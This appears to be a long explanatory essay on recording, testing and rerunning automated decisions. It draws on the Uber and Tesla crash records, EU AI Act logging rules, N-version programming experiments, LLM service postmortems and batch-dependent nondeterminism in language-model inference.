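The software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and the typical goal of that kind of object. Whenever the object's label changed, the software discarded the past positions. It therefore treated a woman who had been walking across the road for seconds as a new object, and usually predicted that she would stay still. If the label then lasted a few tenths of a second, the software had some past positions to use again, but it also treated a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane as likely to travel along the lane. Neither prediction put her in front of the car. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

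At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency and, as designed, delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to step in.

The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a log of error messages would have been empty. The car's standard Volvo modules would not have helped much either, because they kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact and recorded the car's movements, not how Uber's software interpreted the scene. Explaining the crash required the software's intermediate values, which were the labels it gave objects and the paths it predicted for them. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

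The record of the operator's behavior mattered just as much. An inward-facing camera showed that she looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes, and that her final long glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing one. Uber had a policy of spot-checking operators for phone use, but IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the company could not produce documents or logs showing whether or when anyone had done so.

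Recording can also affect the decision. A problem with data recording could make Uber's software switch itself off suddenly and hand the car to the operator. An inquiry should therefore treat the recorder as a part of the decision system that can also fail.

### Benavides v. Tesla: a dispute over the record

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. McGee dropped a phone, reached for it and hit a parked SUV at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

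In such a case, it matters what Autopilot had detected before the crash, and only data from the car can show that. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary for law students, it had detected both the stop sign and the parked car. But the parties fought over crash data said to be missing, whereas the Tempe investigators could go straight to reading theirs.

The kind of inquiry explains part of the difference. The NTSB describes its investigations as having "no formal issues and no adverse parties", and federal law bars the use of its reports in suits for damages over the same accident. Uber could therefore hand over its data without the resulting report being used against it in such a suit, though the underlying facts might still hurt it. In a lawsuit, the data may ruin the company that holds it. A gap in the record then harms both sides, because the injured side can't show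 what happened and the company can't easily show that the gap is innocent.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash* reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla maintains that McGee alone was to blame and that the car had no defect. Its appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the family responded in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects had led to the crash.

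### Who holds the record, and who could have changed it

Sometimes no single organization has all the records needed to tell whether a bug changed an outcome. Equifax knew which of its scores were wrong, but only the lenders knew what they had decided. A lender that had stored each score it received, with the date, and not just "refused", could have checked those scores against Equifax's records to find the decisions that the errors changed.

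If two parties hold overlapping records, the records can be checked against each other. In Tempe, most of the data in the Volvo modules also appeared in Uber's data, and the investigators confirmed that the two agreed on how the car had moved. Uber could not have altered the speeds in its file without contradicting Volvo's, but there was no second source for checking the labels.

A *hash function* can help detect changes to records that exist in only one place. It turns a file of any length into a short number, the hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. With a well-chosen function, nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

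The lender can use this to chain its records together:

1. It computes the hash of the first record and writes it into the second.
2. It computes the hash of the second record, which now includes the first hash, and writes it into the third, and so on.
3. Each evening, it sends the day's last hash to an outsider, such as an auditor or a regulator.

Suppose an employee later changes Mara's score from 550 to 590. The hash of her record changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next record. The employee could recompute every later hash to hide this, but the final hash would then differ from the one the outsider holds. The outsider learns nothing about any applicant from that hash. IBM could have used the same method for Deep Blue's logs, giving the arbiter a hash after each game and keeping the contents secret until 2000.

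The method reveals later changes but not false entries. If the code stored Mara's income wrongly, the chain will preserve the wrong income. It also doesn't reveal decisions that the lender never entered. Printing the hash of Mara's record on her refusal letter would help with missing entries, because she could then show that a record existed and recognise a substitute.

The lender can delete personal data even though nobody can alter the chain, provided the chain contains only hashes and the records themselves are stored elsewhere. Deleting Mara's record then leaves its hash in place. The lender should add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and delete that number when it deletes the record. Otherwise, someone could try one plausible income after another until the hash matched.

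### What the law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit logging rules. They apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The three main duties are set out in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's text of the Act with this year's amendments. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to keep the logs under their control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period, and financial institutions keep their logs under financial-services rules.

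These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the package came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

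The Act also requires less detail than would be useful in an inquiry. Article 12 requires logging of events relevant to spotting risks, to substantial changes in the system and to monitoring it in use. It doesn't list rerunning one person's decision as a purpose, or mention seeds, weights or intermediate values. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. They don't have to include the input when the system wrongly finds no match.

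Six months is short compared with the time a lawsuit can take to begin. The docket number of *Benavides* dates from 2021, about two years after the crash, so a log kept for only six months would have been gone long before the case began. The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, so an investigator in the third year could learn how the system was supposed to work but perhaps not what it did in Mara's case. Authorities can demand the logs under Article 21, but Mara herself would have to rely on a right to an explanation or on disclosure through a court.

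Cars fall largely outside these duties. Under the Act, the European Commission must take the technical requirements, including Article 12, into account when it writes vehicle rules, but it doesn't have to do the same for the retention periods in Articles 19 and 26.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The international bodies ISO and IEC are preparing one on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and a European standard, EN 18229-1, will refer to it. According to VDE, the German engineering association, the European draft covers how to choose which events to log, given a system's risks. It distinguishes changes inside the system, such as sensor values, from changes in its users or surroundings. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European one was out for comment.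 The iTeh Standards catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the international standard, less than six months before the first logging duties begin.

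## Testing before use and noticing faults in use

Nobody opens Mara's record until somebody suspects something is wrong with it. The lender might have found the unit mistake without waiting for her to complain, by testing the system before using it or by monitoring the results afterwards. Both are worth doing, but they catch fewer mistakes than people tend to assume.

### What a clean test run proves

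Even if the system gets all 3,000 of the lender's test applications right, it could still contain a fault that causes an error in one application in 5,000.

Let p be the chance that the system fails on a single application. It then passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run would be a fluke. By the usual convention, we rule out every value of p that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies

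(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*: after n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. (The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above 3/n, a run this clean would happen less than one time in twenty.)

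For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 wrong decisions a year at a larger lender that makes a million. To lower the bound to one wrong decision a year, that lender would need three million clean tests. A single failure during testing raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Repairing the fault doesn't restore the 3/n bound, because the repaired program is a new program that nobody has tested yet.

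Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. The tests would take too long. If an aircraft's control software may fail at most once in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine.

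The bound also assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the same stream of applications that the system will handle in use. At Mara's lender, 0.2% of applications come with payroll data, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about six of them, and the chance that it contained none is only 0.25%. But if the lender tested in spring and connected the payroll company in summer, none of the 3,000 tests would have involved payroll data, so none could have revealed the unit mistake. The bound would no longer apply once the payroll company was connected. It also stops applying when the lender introduces a new version of the model or gets a new kind of customer.

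The tests may also not be independent. If a tester makes 3,000 applications by slightly varying those of 30 people, the run may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, for which the bound is 10%.

### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

If testing can't show that a program's failure rate is low enough, an engineer might add a backup program. Two programs that each fail independently once in 1,000 decisions will both fail on the same decision once in a million. A lender that makes a million decisions a year would then expect one joint failure a year. *N-version programming* extends this idea. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer.

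The calculation depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and could not discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests.

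Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. (The rule of three gives a bound of 1.5% after 200 clean tests, so even the worst program was within it. A program that bad still has a 14% chance of passing 200 tests.)

But the programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Given their individual failure rates, if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed on about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson found 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. Program 20, from California, failed on all 323 inputs on which program 8, from Virginia, failed. By chance, they would have shared about 0.3 failures. Program 20 would have been useless as a backup for program 8, unless their wrong answers differed and someone compared them.

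The shared faults were ordinary misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not in a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for either fault. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so programmers working independently make mistakes in the same places.

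Knight and Leveson concluded that a backup may help much less than a calculation assuming independent failures implies, not that backups are worthless. The benefit depends on how often the backup fails when the main program has failed. If each program fails once in a thousand decisions, and the backup fails in one in ten of the cases where the main program does, a million decisions bring 100 joint failures instead of the one expected under independence. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misstating what was done in it.

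In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of the 48 programs that passed the 200 tests, 27 never failed in the million that followed. The failures again overlapped, with two or more programs failing on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common fault involved the smallest circle containing three points, which the specification asked about. Many programs instead computed the circle passing through all three, which can be much larger. Using different programming languages or different agents did not remove the overlap.

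Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one terrible program accounts for over half of all the failures. Without it, the single-program average would be 173. But voting neutralises such a program without anyone having to identify it. Voting doesn't correct a fault that two of the three programs share. The groups that failed at all did so on 416 inputs on average and 419 at most, apparently nearly always the same inputs.

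Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar result on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five AI-written programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain it would have brought if the programs had failed independently.

Companies also use language models as judges to check the answers of other language models, and these judges share some of their mistakes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, and the nine judges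 were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

A vote among several models can be less accurate than the best of them. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors.

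### When nobody knows the right answer

Knight and Leveson could count failures because they had a trusted program to compare with. The lender has no such program, and nobody has a list of the correct scores it would need to check 3,000 test applications. Software engineers call a way of deciding whether an output is right a *test oracle*, and the lack of one the *test-oracle problem*. Waiting to see who repays doesn't always solve it, because once the lender has refused Mara, it will never learn whether she would have repaid.

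Loud failures are easy to notice even without a good oracle. In one outage described by OpenAI, a configuration change stopped an internal service from retrieving user data, and logins and other requests failed across its products. Anyone could see that something was wrong. But the tests miss a silent failure such as Mara's 550, and so does everyone who then uses the system.

One partial way round the problem is to compare two implementations. The lender could ask a second programmer to write the code that prepares the data, working only from the specification, and then run a month's 20,000 applications through both versions. The two versions would disagree on 40 applications, all with payroll data. That wouldn't show which version is right, but someone could read the 40 files in an afternoon.

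Engineers have used this method in systems that can respond safely when the programs disagree. Knight and Leveson mention the Airbus A310, whose slat and flap control disconnected if its two programs differed by more than a set amount, and a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when its programs disagreed. The lender could send applications on which the programs disagree to a loan officer. But the programs can agree and both be wrong, since two programmers may misread the payroll company's figures in the same way.

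A difference between versions isn't always a fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated complaints that it had got worse. The engineers took several months' worth of versions of the software between the user and the model, and compared the exact input the model received from each. They found two extra line breaks around the description of the agent's tools, but further analysis suggested that these didn't affect performance.

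The other method, which engineers call metamorphic testing, is to check relations that must hold between outputs. The tester doesn't need to know Mara's correct score to know that it shouldn't depend on how her income is reported. If she scores 660 when she types in 48,000 a year but 550 when the payroll company sends 4,000 a month, at least one score is wrong.

Whether this kind of test catches a fault depends heavily on the relation chosen. Another sensible relation is that a higher income should never lower the score. If Mara's monthly pay rises to 5,000, the faulty code computes r as 2.4 and raises her score from 550 to 574, so the relation holds and the test misses the fault. A tester could also catch the penalty that lost Tomas his loan by filling in the empty telephone box and seeing the score rise by 110 points, but only if it occurred to someone that the box shouldn't affect the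 score.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes silent failures in a large AI service in unusual detail. Anthropic makes the Claude language models, which then included Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5, and runs them on three kinds of chips. In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent, and eventually found three bugs, none of them in the models' weights.

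| Bug | Began | What went wrong | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers meant for much longer texts | Fix on 4 September |
| Corruption | 25 August | A wrong setting made unsuitable words likely, such as Thai in an English answer | Reversed on 2 September |
| Compiler | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

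The routing bug affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests over servers, which accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Once a conversation had landed on a wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too, so some users were badly affected while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never went above 0.18%.

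The corruption bug was easier to notice, since a Thai word in the middle of an English sentence is a fairly reliable sign of a fault. The programmer Simon Willison quoted an early notice in which Anthropic reported that a faulty rollout had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, until 28 August. Those dates match the corruption bug, which remained in Sonnet 4 until 2 September. If it was the same bug, Anthropic reversed it for Opus 4.1 several days before it did so for Sonnet 4.

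The compiler bug has the longest history. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the program then picks one at random from the likeliest. At a temperature setting of zero, it should always pick the most probable token. In December 2024, engineers noticed that on Google's TPU chips the program occasionally dropped that token. Two steps of the calculation rounded numbers differently, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround.

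In August 2025, the engineers rewrote this part of the code to handle the rounding properly and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the problem that made it necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip. To find the most likely tokens quickly, the program used an approximate method that was supposed to be inaccurate only about unlikely ones. The compiler fault sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, though only for certain models and for certain numbers of requests processed together.

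A correct repair had therefore triggered a new failure. An investigator who looked only for mistakes in the August code would have missed the cause, an older fault in another company's software. The bug was also hard to study because it came and went depending on which operations ran just before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, and reversed the change there as a precaution. They finally exposed the bug by running the same short program on an ordinary processor, which gave correct results, and on a TPU, which gave wrong ones. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method, which is only slightly slower.

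Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the running log of the incident, shows that the company worked out the extent of the problem gradually. On 9 September, the log listed two resolved bugs and a continuing investigation into Opus 4.1. Three days later, the company added Opus 3 to the models affected.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations (sets of test questions it runs on its models) missed the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look contradictory. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's routine change.

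Anthropic's internal privacy rules were another obstacle. They restrict when engineers may read users' conversations, especially ones the user hasn't reported as feedback. The rules protect users, but they also kept engineers from seeing the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. Besides storing a complete record, somebody therefore has to decide in advance who may read it and when.

### Why the evaluations missed it

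Some arithmetic helps explain why a company with so many tests learned of the problem from its users. The accuracies here are invented, since Anthropic didn't publish any.

Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, and the routing bug cuts this to 40% on the requests it affects. If the bug affects 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 0.32 percentage points (0.8% of 40). If it affects 16%, accuracy falls by 6.4 points.

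Now compare a healthy version with a faulty one by giving each n questions. Scores vary by chance, so a small drop proves nothing unless n is large. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% *power*, which means that the test detects a real drop of the given size four times out of five. If the true accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the number of questions each version needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

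The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| Share of test requests affected | Overall accuracy | Drop | Questions per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 79.68% | 0.32 points | about 247,000 |
| 16% | 73.6% | 6.4 points | about 680 |
| 100% | 40% | 40 points | about 20 |

(A common shortcut treats the faulty version's scores as varying no more than the healthy version's. It gives about 245,000 and 610 for the first two rows.)

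The drop is squared in the formula, so a drop half as big takes four times as many questions to detect. So in early August, an evaluation of ordinary size had almost no chance of detecting the routing bug, even if it ran on the live system. If it ran on separate servers that didn't have the bug, it couldn't have detected the bug with any number of questions.

The last row suggests that the engineers should have tested each group of servers separately, since about 20 questions per group would have revealed the problem. A user whose whole conversation went to a wrong server was in effect running such a test. They saw accuracy of 40%, not 79.68%, and could tell within an hour that something was off. Their complaint was better evidence than the company's average, but it looked just like a complaint from someone who had had bad luck. Anthropic has promised to run evaluations continuously on its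 live systems, which should help if it breaks the results down by server.

Outsiders who try to monitor a model have the same sampling problem. In a Hacker News discussion in January 2026, one of the people behind SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding ability, criticised a public tracker that apparently ran 50 tasks once a day. At 80% accuracy, chance alone typically moves a 50-task score by five to six percentage points. They recommended running 300 tasks, five or ten times a day. In the same discussion, a member of the Claude Code team confirmed that there had been a fault, introduced on 26 January and reversed on the 28th, though this doesn't show that 50 tasks a day were enough to justify suspecting one.

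Besides chance, the test machines can add noise to the results. Anthropic ran one coding benchmark repeatedly with the same model and tasks, varying only the machines' computing resources. The share of attempts that failed because of the machines fell from 5.8% with the strictest limits to 0.5% with no limits. That difference is almost as large as the drop in the worst hour of the routing bug.

### The postmortems of 2026

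Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces another round of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products, only one of which was a bug in the ordinary sense.

On 4 March, the company deliberately lowered the default for how long the model reasons before answering, because long waits had made the program seem frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers.

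On 26 March, engineers made a change that was meant to save money when a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour. The program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing track of why it had done things. To users, it seemed forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most sessions. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. (When they later gave the faulty change to Opus 4.7 for review, along with all the surrounding code, it found the bug. The older Opus 4.6 did not.)

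Finally, on 16 April, they added an instruction telling the model to write no more than 25 words between actions. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. They found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after they removed instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, and they took the instruction out on 20 April. If the drop means a fall from 80% accuracy to 77%, detecting it reliably takes about 2,900 questions per version.

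A user who noticed that Claude Code had got worse in April could not tell whether the cause was a policy, a coding mistake or a badly worded instruction. Mara, Tomas and Ines were in much the same position with their three identical letters.

OpenAI's investigation of Codex in October 2025 found no single large cause for the decline in performance, according to Tibo. The team found several small ones, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It also found that the model was working from summaries of earlier conversation in a growing share of sessions, and that accuracy fell with each summary. The model writes these summaries when it runs out of room for the full conversation. Some of the decline may therefore have come from a change in use rather than a new fault. In May 2026, Editor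 J reported in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that the head of Codex had acknowledged two further bugs, which had degraded GPT-5.5 for 48 hours.

Users of coding agents running on GLM-5 models from the Chinese company Zhipu saw garbled or repetitive text, according to the summary in *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*. Engineers got good answers when they tried the same requests in a normal test environment, and they reproduced the failures only when they simulated the live system's heavy load. Under that load, the software could reuse a piece of memory for one request before it had finished writing another request's data there, and it could also read data that hadn't fully arrived.

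Zhipu's remedy needs no oracle. To save time, many systems let a fast method guess the next few tokens, and the main model then accepts or rejects the guesses. Zhipu's engineers noticed that the main model accepted unusually few guesses when the text was garbled and unusually many when it was repetitive. They now stop an answer automatically when the acceptance rate gets too low or too high. This catches gibberish, but it would not catch a fluent wrong answer.

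This kind of monitoring still has no standard method. NIST held three workshops on it and recorded repeated calls for guidance on methods (NIST, 2026). Meanwhile, complaints spread faster than anyone can check them. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes one from 24 October 2026, when an engineer who had just announced he was leaving the Claude Code team asked online whether Opus 5.5 had become "dumber". The post had more than 900,000 views by the next afternoon. A public tracker that tests the model on the same 78 hard questions every day had shown no change up to 23 October, but it had no result yet for the day of the post. It also keeps the model's reasoning effort fixed, so it would have missed a change like the one Anthropic made in March.

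## Running the decision again

A complaint or an odd figure on a monitor gives the lender a reason to check a particular decision. A *rerun*, which means running the same decision again from its record, is a stronger test than reading the record, because records have gaps and two people may read the same one differently. If the lender believes that Mara's application and that day's code and weights produced her score of 550, it can run them again and check whether the score is 550. It can also rerun the decision with one thing changed, which reading the record doesn't allow.

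Mara's score comes from a short formula, so rerunning it will almost certainly give the same result. Larger systems often give a different result the second time, even when nobody has deliberately changed anything. The cause may be a fault, or it may be normal rounding differences, which arise when a computer adds the same numbers in a different order.

### A thousand and two fours

Computers keep a fixed number of digits for most numbers and round off the rest. A machine that keeps three digits, for example, can store 1000 (as 1.00 × 10³) and 1010 but nothing in between, so it rounds any number between them to the nearer one. Suppose this machine adds 1000, 4 and 4.

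| Order of addition | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1000 + 4 = 1004, stored as 1000 | 1000 + 4 = 1004, stored as 1000 |
| The fours first | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1000 + 8 = 1008, stored as 1010 |

If a lender approves everyone who scores at least 1005, it refuses this applicant in the first case and lends to them in the second, even though the input, the formula and the machine are the same.

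Language models commonly use a number format called BF16, which keeps eight binary digits, or between two and three decimal ones. Even in a far more precise format, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all tiny.

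### Why the order changes from one run to the next

The usual explanation is timing. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, divides a long sum among many cores that work at once. If each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions can vary from run to run.

Horace He argues in a September 2025 article that this explanation misses the main cause in language-model servers. His argument starts with a simple test in which multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time, even though many cores are working in parallel.

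Repeated runs can give the same result because the small programs that do this arithmetic, called *kernels*, rarely let the order of addition depend on which core finishes first. To add 100 numbers, a kernel might give 20 to each of five cores and then combine the five subtotals in a fixed order, so the cores' timing doesn't affect the total. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model normally produces its next token without any step that depends on which core finishes first.

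The way the kernel divides the work does vary. A server processes requests from many users together, in a *batch*, because this is faster. A large batch has enough sums to keep every core busy computing whole ones. When a batch is too small for that, the kernel may split each sum among several cores. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding.

So the answer to one user's question can depend on how busy the server is, although the other users' text doesn't leak into the answer. If somebody could send all the same requests again in the same batches, everyone would get the same answers. In that sense the server is *deterministic*, meaning that the same input under the same conditions always gives the same output. But a user can't see or control the other requests, so the variation looks random to them.

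To measure the effect, Horace He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was zero, which should rule out random choices, but the model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

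Two of these answers picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time, so an investigator who required an exact match would almost always report a failure to reproduce the answer. But an answer that says Feynman was born in Queens doesn't conflict with one that says New York City, because Queens is part of New York City. Investigators therefore have to decide what counts as the same result before they rerun anything.

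Rounding can change the next token only where two candidates are nearly tied, but one changed token can change everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually had little in common. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got a different final answer to 33 of 1,319 maths problems.

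A *batch-invariant* kernel removes this dependence by adding the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. For example, when a model combines information from 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split them into four equal parts, but the number of parts depends on how many cores are free. A batch-invariant kernel always uses a fixed piece size. If that size is 256, it splits the tokens into three pieces of 256 and a last piece of the remaining 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman came out identical.

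Deterministic processing is slower. On a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts with its default settings, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with an improved version of one kernel.

### Twelve ways to run the same model

Batch size is only one of the conditions that affect rounding. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested two kinds of GPU, in groups of two or four, with batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests, which makes 12 combinations. They ran four models on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, always at temperature zero for the main comparison, and repeated everything in three number formats. (They presented the work at the NeurIPS conference under the title *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.)

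The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy over the 12 combinations, in percentage points, on 30 problems from a mathematics competition. FP16 keeps 11 binary digits and FP32 keeps 24.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

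With 30 problems, 9.15 points is a little under three problems. The first two models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which creates more chances for a near-tie. In one example, the two most likely next words, "have" and "know", had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64% in one run. In another run, "know" was ahead by almost six percentage points.

With extra digits, rounding decides such a tie much less often, but it still can. On a larger set of problems, the first model's answers differed somewhere for over 90% of the problems in BF16 and for 2.2% in FP32. Because FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, Yuan and colleagues also tried storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. This needed 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing answers below 3.4%.

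Horace He quotes the paper by Yuan and colleagues as an example of the timing explanation. Its measurements don't depend on that explanation, though, because Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware and the batch size, both of which should matter if He is right.

### Deterministic modes in late 2026

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running open models on a server, now have deterministic modes, which are off unless the operator turns them on. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta and lists the models the developers have tested it on. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains how to make random choices repeatable as well, by sending the same seed with the request.

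The loss of speed from deterministic inference depends heavily on the setup. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode and recommends it mainly for debugging. Gond and colleagues found that one request needing determinism slowed down the other ten in its batch, cutting the server's total output from 931 tokens a second to about 415. Their system instead generates text the fast way, checks it in short stretches under fixed conditions, and goes back whenever the check gives a different token.

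Xin and colleagues found that each token took roughly 1.7 to 10 times as long as normal in the built-in modes. Their method fixes only the choices that depend on the batch and otherwise keeps the fast kernels, reducing this to between 1.04 and 1.17 times. The Chinese company DeepSeek also reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built batch-invariant kernels into both training and use with minimal loss of speed. If such results hold up on other systems, speed will no longer be much of an excuse for not making decisions repeatable.

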